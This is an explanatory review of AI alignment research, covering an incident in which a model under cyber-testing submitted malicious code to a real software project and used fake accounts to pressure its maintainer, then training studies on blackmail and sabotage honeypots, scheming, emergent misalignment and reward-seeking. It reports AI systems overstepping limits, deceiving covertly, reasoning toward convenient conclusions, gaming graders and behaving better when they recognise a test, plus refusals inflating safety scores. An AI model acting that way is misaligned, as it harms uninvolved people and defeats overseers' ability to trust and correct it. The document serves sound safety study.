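In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The model, which is much more capable than Claude 4, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept it. The attack caused no real-world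 harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models were off. The results show how the model behaved without outside restraints, so they are weak evidence of how often users of a released product would encounter such behaviour.

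*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the attack in a simulation, starting from the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

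With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models were inconsistent in the same way. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But the result depends somewhat on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

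To test whether this was limited to one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its assigned task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
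|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but this was mainly because it faced an obstacle, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

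The Claude models that came after Mythos 5 did much better. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an article on the technology news site XenoSpectrum, reports that Anthropic and AISI differ on why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did this much more often. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real work.

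OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend, with each newer model making more attacks. But GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. The attacks were still outside its assigned task.

### A gap in coverage or between knowing and acting?

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the difference between what the model says and what it does reflects a gap in training coverage. A question about harm resembles the chats on which models receive so much safety training, and it draws attention to the harm, whereas nothing in the middle of a task prompts the model to consider it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people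 or systems.

The effect of the explicit prohibition also fits this explanation. Following instructions is a large part of what RLHF trains, and an instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs. The 16 clarifications, which only implied that it should not attack, never stopped it. The model apparently had the facts it needed but did not use them to limit its own actions.

It is also not clear that the model "knew" at the time that the attack was harmful. Its answer to a separate question shows what it concludes when asked, but not what influenced its actions during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the attack. As the task went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that suited the task but that the evidence did not support.

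Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and missing coverage explains less of it. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of simulation, although many human developers have such files.

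This one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was a real person. There were good arguments for that conclusion, and arguments against it were likely to be bad. A comparison between models is stronger evidence, since Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise that training favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. That would resemble one explanation for Claude 4's blackmail, that capabilities training is itself a source of the misbehaviour, which is the explanation Anthropic's experiments tested least well. More safety training in agentic settings should fix much of the problem if the main cause is missing coverage, but it has to work against another part of training if rewards for finishing tasks also favour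 convenient conclusions. AISI's researchers lacked the detailed information about Mythos 5's training needed to tell which is the case.

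## Does teaching a model reasons work better than correcting single failures?

Teaching a model reasons usually works better than correcting single failures in the experiments that compare the two. Claude misbehaved much less after training on examples that explained why an action was right than after training on examples that only showed the right action. The improvement also extended to situations quite unlike the examples. But the effect can be fragile, and in one study a few contradictory examples outweighed a very large body of text about how the model should behave. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reasons, because training data that contain reasons tend to be better in other ways too.

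### The argument from reasons

With a single correction, the model has to work out the rule itself, and the correction about Norway fits both "check the premise of a question" and "contradict the user". Suppose the training answer adds that an invented explanation would leave the user believing something false and perhaps acting on it. This reason supports the first rule. It also applies when a user asks about refunds for a product recall that never happened, even if no training example mentions refunds. A developer can write down the main reasons for good behaviour but cannot list every case, so training could generalise far beyond its examples if models learned the reasons and applied them.

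One hypothesis behind Claude's constitution, according to *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), is that good values and judgement generalise better than unexplained rules. A model that understands why a rule exists can use that reason to work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't cover. There is also a reasonable case for the opposite view. Values are vague and may not constrain a model much in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a long list of explicit rules covers more cases and leaves less to interpretation.

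The argument also assumes that the model uses the reason when it acts. Claude Mythos 5 could say, when asked, that attacking the software maintainer would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. So a model may know a reason that has little effect on what it does.

### Refusals with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues did not yet know what caused Claude 4's blackmail when they first tried to stop it by training on situations like the test. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypot tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime)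 fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the tests.

For the next attempt, they gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses in the transcripts, for example to oppose deception, to object openly to rules it found unjust and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training the model on the responses. The new responses discussed ethics much more. In one transcript written without the instructions, an AI that assesses damaged ships rejects sabotage in two sentences, because sabotage would compromise the AI's integrity and create unpredictable risks. In one written with them, an AI that could alter its performance data notes that this would falsify records, agrees that the humans are using an unfair measure, and decides to say so through the proper channels.

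Both sets of transcripts show the AI declining to misbehave, but training on the second set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar difference when they cut the sets they compared to exactly 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples does not explain it.

A low score on these honeypots could still reflect a narrow fix, because the training scenarios were designed to resemble them. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set of chats without honeypots, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid and are responsible for it. It asks whether anyone has fixed the fault that made an earlier automated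 response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up human approval instead.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Honeypot transcripts, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot transcripts with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same kind, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
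| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data did as well as a set of honeypot transcripts 28 times larger. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests a much broader range of situations. This is the strongest evidence in the study for the careful-reasoning hypothesis. The training and the test used different formats and put the AI in different roles, and they shared mainly the kind of ethical consideration involved.

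Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the synthetic honeypots, almost never resorts to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on the honeypots. The comparison is only suggestive, since these models differ in many other ways. Still, it illustrates a danger of correcting single failures. Training on scenarios that resemble a test can stop the test from detecting a wider problem without fixing that problem.

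### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution before any chat training. They trained a base model on AI-written documents that resembled ordinary pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts discussing the constitution, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution does not directly mention such scenarios. Performance was still improving when the set reached 350 million tokens.

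The stories were meant to convey a character's reasons as well as its actions. About 12,000 of them narrate the character's thoughts as it sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know why the stories work. They think the emphasis on psychological health matters, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well.

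A model could learn to recite the constitution without behaving any differently. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared many experimental models. Those that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less often, which makes pure memorisation unlikely. The correlation doesn't show that knowing the constitution caused the good behaviour, because the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and a larger or better set could improve all three scores separately.

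In the experiment with four versions of a small Claude model, the versions that had trained on constitutional documents started reinforcement learning with better scores and stayed ahead as it continued. Those that had also trained on high-quality chat examples did best.

Variety in the training data also helps by itself. Adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to the training chats sped up progress on the honeypots, even though these additions contained no explanation of why any action was right.

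### Identical examples, different values

Li and colleagues studied the effect of such documents more systematically. They used model spec midtraining. A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, is a developer's description of how its model should behave. In midtraining, developers train the model on a large and varied set of synthetic documents about its spec, after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour.

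In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same chats, in which the assistant expresses preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The chats fit both values equally well, so the difference must come from the documents. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the chats.

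The agentic experiment used a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of shutdown can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust ends-justify-the-means reasoning. The spec also draws on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short exchanges of one question and one answer. In the test, a honeypot much like Claude 4's, the model can prevent its own replacement by leaking data or endangering an employee.

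| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The examples in the middle row already contained reasoning about the spec, yet they had fairly little effect on Qwen2.5 unless the model had also been trained on documents explaining the spec. But the advantage of this midtraining can disappear with enough examples. When Li and colleagues increased the number to 80,000, Qwen3 almost stopped misbehaving with or without it.

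They also compared reasons with rules directly, using three specs that shared the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into detailed subrules and was as long as the second. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. The explanations had a clearer advantage on one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. These results go against the worry that values leave more room for convenient interpretation.

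Google DeepMind tried a similar combination on Gemini 3 Flash. Its *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports that chat fine-tuning after training on the documents effectively instilled traits that held up outside the training distribution.

### Contradictory examples and unfamiliar rules

The most thorough independent test is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeated the cheese experiment on six models to test whether the documents and the chats had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. They clearly did in six of twelve comparisons, one result was marginal, and the other five showed no clear effect. The agentic result was much easier to reproduce. In their own training runs, Baines and colleagues measured misbehaviour rates of 6% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3.

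In the main experiment by Baines and colleagues, a model assigns trading crews to voyages in an invented world. It can follow a set of rules called the Charter, which never mentions cost, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. They trained another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the first copy followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, as expected from the cheese experiment.

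Then Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first copy's rate of following the Charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second copy's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. In chat, the first copy still discussed and endorsed the Charter about as much as before, so someone who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change.

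This is less surprising than the proportions suggest, because the other 98% of the examples carry no information about which motive is right. The 164 are the only evidence fine-tuning provides about it. But real training data also contain mistakes, and rewards for finishing a task can favour the wrong motive in the same way. In the agentic test, the documents gave some protection. When 2% of the examples contradicted the spec, misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, but was 65% without it.

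Teaching reasons is meant to help models handle cases that nobody demonstrated, but the results on such cases were modest. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about the Charter and 19% if it had not. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit was smaller still when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone apply them. In a separate experiment with a fictional programming language, fine-tuning on four of its rules made models of every size less likely to use four others that they had only read about.

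These tests demand accurate memory for rules, but they provide little evidence about whether teaching reasons helps a model generalise. The Charter settles ties between crews by days since their last voyage, then by recorded deferrals, then by registry rank. AI systems wrote the documents from a brief that gives the dispatcher no deeper purpose than to apply the Charter exactly. Nobody could work out a missing clause from that purpose, whereas a model that understands why blackmail is wrong could apply that reason to a new form of coercion.

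Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents further. Baines and colleagues tested this on a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. When the model answered without reasoning first, the documents raised its rate of following the Charter by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. When it reasoned first, its reasoning often discussed the Charter, sometimes in phrases that appeared only in the documents, but it then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was not applying them.

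OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more negative result. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios that show an AI choosing the right action and its reasons for doing so. They trained a second copy on scenarios in which the AI chooses the wrong action, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. On agentic tests, the copies' average scores did not differ significantly. On most chat tests, the first two copies behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third.

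The result fits Li and colleagues' finding that documents need to be combined with examples, because OpenAI deliberately did no safety training after training on the documents. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's success using stories followed only by generic chat training, although the documents, models and tests all differed.

### Deliberative alignment and its stress test

OpenAI introduced its own method of teaching principles in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). In ordinary RLHF, the developer's safety policies guide the people or models that label the answers, but the model is trained only on the resulting labels. The paper argues that models then have to infer the standard from examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundaries unclear.

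Deliberative alignment teaches a model the policies themselves. A model that writes out its reasoning is given a prompt and the relevant policy, and produces reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model with access to the policy filters these examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it unaided. The same reward model then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, became better at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that merely look suspicious.

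OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, investigated how far such training carries over. They wanted to prevent scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. As a simpler stand-in, they measured covert actions, in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) lists the principles they taught versions of o3 and o4-mini. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, to refuse and alert a human if it cannot comply, and to make no exceptions for unfamiliar situations or the greater good.

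The training tasks covered only one kind of covert action. The model received tasks that it could complete only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to decline and say why (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*). It also received nearly identical tasks with a legitimate solution, which kept it from learning to decline everything. Different researchers independently built the tests, which included 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The tests covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance, misrepresenting facts and other faults absent from the training tasks.

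Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The models' reasoning usually included references to the principles, even though the prompts no longer contained them. Behaviour learned from one narrow type of task therefore carried over to a wide range of others. These figures compare the models before and after the whole procedure, so they do not separate the effect of the principles from that of thousands of examples of honest behaviour.

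The improvement was smaller on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently there, so the reductions are not directly comparable, and it says it does not fully understand why the effect was smaller.

In the remaining failures, the models sometimes reasoned as if they had never heard of the principles, and sometimes cited the rule against lying and then lied. In rare cases they invented a principle that required lying. Hobbhahn suspects that reinforcement learning had trained the models to pursue task completion and to find arguments for whatever this required. The researchers read the models' reasoning and counted only cases with clear intent to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser standard would roughly double the rates.

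A further experiment shows how a model can learn a principle without its purpose. The researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, then gave it the anti-scheming training. It then tried to sabotage GPT-5 much less often, but sometimes it announced that it was going to do so, carried out the sabotage, and emailed people to let them know. It was obeying the rule against covert action without serving the rule's purpose, which is to let humans prevent harm.

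The effects of the anti-scheming training held up fairly well under later training on coding tasks. After reinforcement learning that used over 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training, the rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. The model cited the principles in 65.8% of cases, down from 81.5%, and more often wrote that finishing the task took priority.

### Is it the reasoning that helps?

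In *Teaching Claude Why*, "reasoning" means the explanation that Claude gives the user. Kutasov and colleagues switched off extended thinking, the private working-out that a model can do before it answers, in all the data they used to compare refusals and advice. The experiments therefore show that training on explained answers leads to better actions, but not that the model reaches those actions by reasoning from the explanations.

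The answers that included explanations may have worked better because they were better in other ways. The instructions used to elicit ethical reasoning also called for honesty, openness and deference to humans, so the transcripts differ in attitude as well as in argument. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. That step could have improved the reasons, the tone, the judgement or all of them. A cleaner experiment would compare equally polished answers that reach the same decision for good reasons and for bad ones. Li and colleagues' comparison of explanations with subrules comes closest to this, because the specs were the same length and the models were trained on the same amount of data.

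Training may also have changed what kind of character the models expect to play. If a model comes to expect that the assistant is a decent character, it can avoid blackmail because such a character would, without weighing any argument. This would explain why stories about ordinary difficult conversations reduce misbehaviour in honeypots. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on small models in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*. They trained some models to answer harmful questions as a fictional person of strong moral character, and others to give plain refusals to the same questions. On harmful requests from a separate collection, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 complied 2.3% of the time after the first kind of training and 16.7% after the second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 0.6% and 5.2%. But the rest of the training data also differed, and models that already had safety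 training showed no consistent gain.

If the model's character is stable, it hardly matters to users whether training produced it through argument or expectation. The danger is that the model treats the character as a role to perform. A LessWrong commenter on *Model Spec Midtraining* worried that a model that already has an identity might treat the documents as a description of how its developers want it to appear, and play along. The researchers replied that midtraining normally comes before the model has such an identity. In their agentic tests, however, they applied it to models that had already been through chat training, so their reply does not cover those results.

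A third possibility is that the models recognised the test, and the anti-scheming experiment gives direct evidence for this. After the training, in about 5% of cases, up from about 2%, o3 wrote that someone was testing its honesty or alignment. The researchers then edited the models' reasoning. Removing such thoughts raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24% in one set of cases, and inserting them lowered it from 24% to 18% in another. Hobbhahn thinks that test recognition very probably cannot explain the whole improvement, which seems right given how large the improvement was. The two Claude models in Anthropic's experiments had finished pretraining before the company published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it, but they could still have noticed that it looked contrived.

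Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model trained with the full set of Anthropic's methods, scored 0% on the blackmail tests. Kutasov and colleagues write that this result describes performance only on their current tests, and that they cannot rule out harmful autonomous actions in scenarios they did not test. They also do not believe that explanations, documents and stories would make a model less likely to learn to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

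## When training in one area changes behaviour in others, what has been learned?

Training in one area can change how a model behaves in largely unrelated areas. Fine-tuning on insecure code has made models hostile to people, and rewarding good conduct in conversations about health has made a model cheat less at programming. In both cases the model learned something broader than the behaviour in its examples. It may have taken on a worse or better character. A model trained with rewards may instead have learned to work out what its grader will score highly, and good behaviour alone does not show which happened.

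### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and calls for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

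Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not go on to misbehave elsewhere, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. Giving students the insecure code they ask for is helpful. The first model was trained on examples of hiding flaws from users who trusted it, which is malicious, and it had apparently learned the malice along with the code.

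One explanation is that the model learned what kind of character to play. To predict text from the web, a model has to imitate many kinds of writer, and later training picks one of these characters, or personas, to be the assistant. An assistant that hides security flaws is more likely to be a malicious character than a kind one with a single odd habit. Training on such examples therefore makes the model more likely to adopt a malicious persona, which it uses to answer questions on every subject.

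*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reviews the evidence for this explanation. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that correspond to toxic personas, and strengthening these patterns reliably made models misbehave on a wide range of tasks. Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice suppresses other patterns, associated with explaining and advising, and that restoring them can make the model behave well again. Both experiments changed the internal activity directly, so they are better evidence than a resemblance between the model's answers and a villain's.

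Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues pretrained models on data that included ways to exploit flaws in scoring, then trained them in environments with such flaws. The models learned to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, and at about the same time began trying to sabotage safety work. Telling a model during training that it should misbehave makes it less likely to misbehave later, when nobody tells it to. The class on computer security probably worked for the same reason, since in both cases the bad behaviour no longer implies a bad character.

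The misconduct is broad but uneven, and most answers in Betley and colleagues' experiment were still normal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before any harmful training gave some indication of how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The harmful training also shifted internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions. This is roughly what one would expect if the carry-over depends on how similarly the model represents two prompts.

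Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to look for a version of the model that learned its narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but they found no strong example.

Emergent misalignment is a serious problem for the narrow-fix hypothesis as a general claim about training, because a narrow set of examples changed answers on many subjects. This does not show that corrections in RLHF will spread as widely, or in the right direction, since faults in the training data may spread as far as the behaviour it was meant to teach.

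### Rewarding fifteen traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues investigated whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They described fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown), and twelve domains, including health, law, creative writing and mathematics. A language model combined traits with domains to write realistic conversations, each with criteria for a good response. The conversations were meant to be hard enough that neither general helpfulness nor a refusal would be enough.

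In one of them, the assistant has cited a clinical trial of turmeric for Crohn's disease. The user, who is about to publish a blog post, cannot find the trial and asks whether it is real. The criteria require a clear retraction, no invented citations and a summary of what the evidence does support. In another, someone wants brighter status lights on a fleet of 620 working robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. A good response avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change and explains what could still go wrong with a smaller update.

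These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard mixture. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the model trained on both kinds of data scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

That result is mostly in-distribution. The more interesting comparison used 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, covering deception, reward hacking, safety, health and other subjects. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The error bars reflect variation between samples but not between training runs, so a lucky run could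 account for some of the differences.

In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health for the 5%. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and was significantly worse on one. The scores below come from four of these evaluations, and higher is better.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
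| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference was not significant, so the evidence that good conduct spreads is weakest on an evaluation from Betley and colleagues' work, one of the tests designed to show how bad conduct spreads. But the baseline already did well on that evaluation, which left little room for improvement.

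The transfer also worked in the other direction. A model whose 5% excluded all health and science conversations still improved on ten evaluations of physical and mental health, some scored with criteria that doctors had written.

How much these tests differ from the training depends on whether one compares the wording or the response required. A question about Crohn's disease and a coding task with no honest solution share very little wording, but the right response to both is to admit what one cannot support. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that the training and the tests may share such features. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that, if good conduct depends on a few broad tendencies, training on some examples of a tendency should improve behaviour on other examples of it.

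In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate OpenAI's results with open models. They made their own training data because OpenAI had not released the details of its data. With GPT-OSS-20B they reproduced the main results, including improvement in domains that the training did not cover. Other models gave much weaker results. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

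### The same conversations with a different reward

To check whether the conversations alone had caused the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, this model showed no significant improvement over the baseline, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on rewarding the traits, not just on practice with difficult conversations.

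This control covers less than the main results do. Five of its ten evaluations concern health or emotional support, and none measures scheming or cheating on code, so the control doesn't show whether a helpfulness reward would have improved behaviour in those two areas.

Refusals account for part of the improvement. On the alignment evaluations, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time and the baseline 13.2%. In everyday chats, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average.

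But seven of those 20 evaluations measured the traits that the training had rewarded. On the other 13, the average advantage is about 0.06. The advantage was almost zero for scheming and for deception in written reasoning, so the improvement on these two tests came almost entirely from cases in which at least one model refused. Refusing can be the honest choice in a test of scheming, but it is a less impressive improvement than learning to do the task honestly.

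The results on cheating at code also vary with the measure. The trained model did much better on the main evaluation of impossible coding tasks, but in a separate analysis of such tasks, the two models misbehaved at similar rates, 49.7% and 47.3%.

### Evidence for one underlying trait

If a few broad tendencies determine how well a model behaves, models that do well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this on 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, using 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

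The average was 0.107. In 10,000 random shuffles of the scores, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. So the evaluations have something in common, but a model's rank on one is usually a poor guide to its rank on another.

The first principal component, the weighted combination of evaluations that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible, explained 28.2% of the variance. With only 13 models, some combination will always explain a large share by chance. When the scores were shuffled, the first component explained between 15.3% and 20.8%.

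A low average correlation and a fairly strong first component can occur together if the evaluations form clusters, as some do. Two evaluations of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, ranked the models similarly. Two evaluations of reward hacking did not, even though they are supposed to measure the same fault.

Scores might also correlate because more capable models do better on everything. After Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each score that general capability could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.063, though the first component still explained 28.8% of the variance. A component calculated from the other evaluations predicted how models ranked on the one left out, with an average correlation of 0.288, or 0.165 after the same adjustment.

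These correlations are decent evidence that the scores are not completely independent, but poor evidence that a single trait lies behind them. Even strong correlations would not prove that such a trait exists inside the models. All 13 models came from one company, which improved its training in many ways between o3 and GPT-5.5, and several separate improvements would raise many scores together. The training experiments are more convincing, because only 5% of the data changed and many scores still rose. A persona that is honest and careful in general would explain this, but so might the fact that every test has a grader.

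### Pleasing the grader

Reward-seeking means acting to get a high score from a grader, whether or not the result is what people wanted. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scoring system of a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. For example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

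*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure this tendency, and the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives more detail. The tendency is difficult to measure because a model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, unless the models believe that the grader rewards something the developers don't intend.

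Stating such a conflict in the prompt is unreliable because models may disbelieve it or recognise it as a test. A reward-seeker that recognises the test can give whatever answer it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on synthetic news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

They began with choices of coding style that carry no moral weight, such as whether to write a repeated operation in Python as a loop or as a more compact "comprehension". One copy of a model learned from its documents that the grader rewards comprehensions while another party, for example the users, prefers loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

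grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other party, and zero for one that ignores both. A single copy of the model would not be enough, because it might start writing comprehensions merely because the documents brought them to mind, or because it inferred that users like them too. With two copies and a conflict in each, these effects should mostly cancel out.

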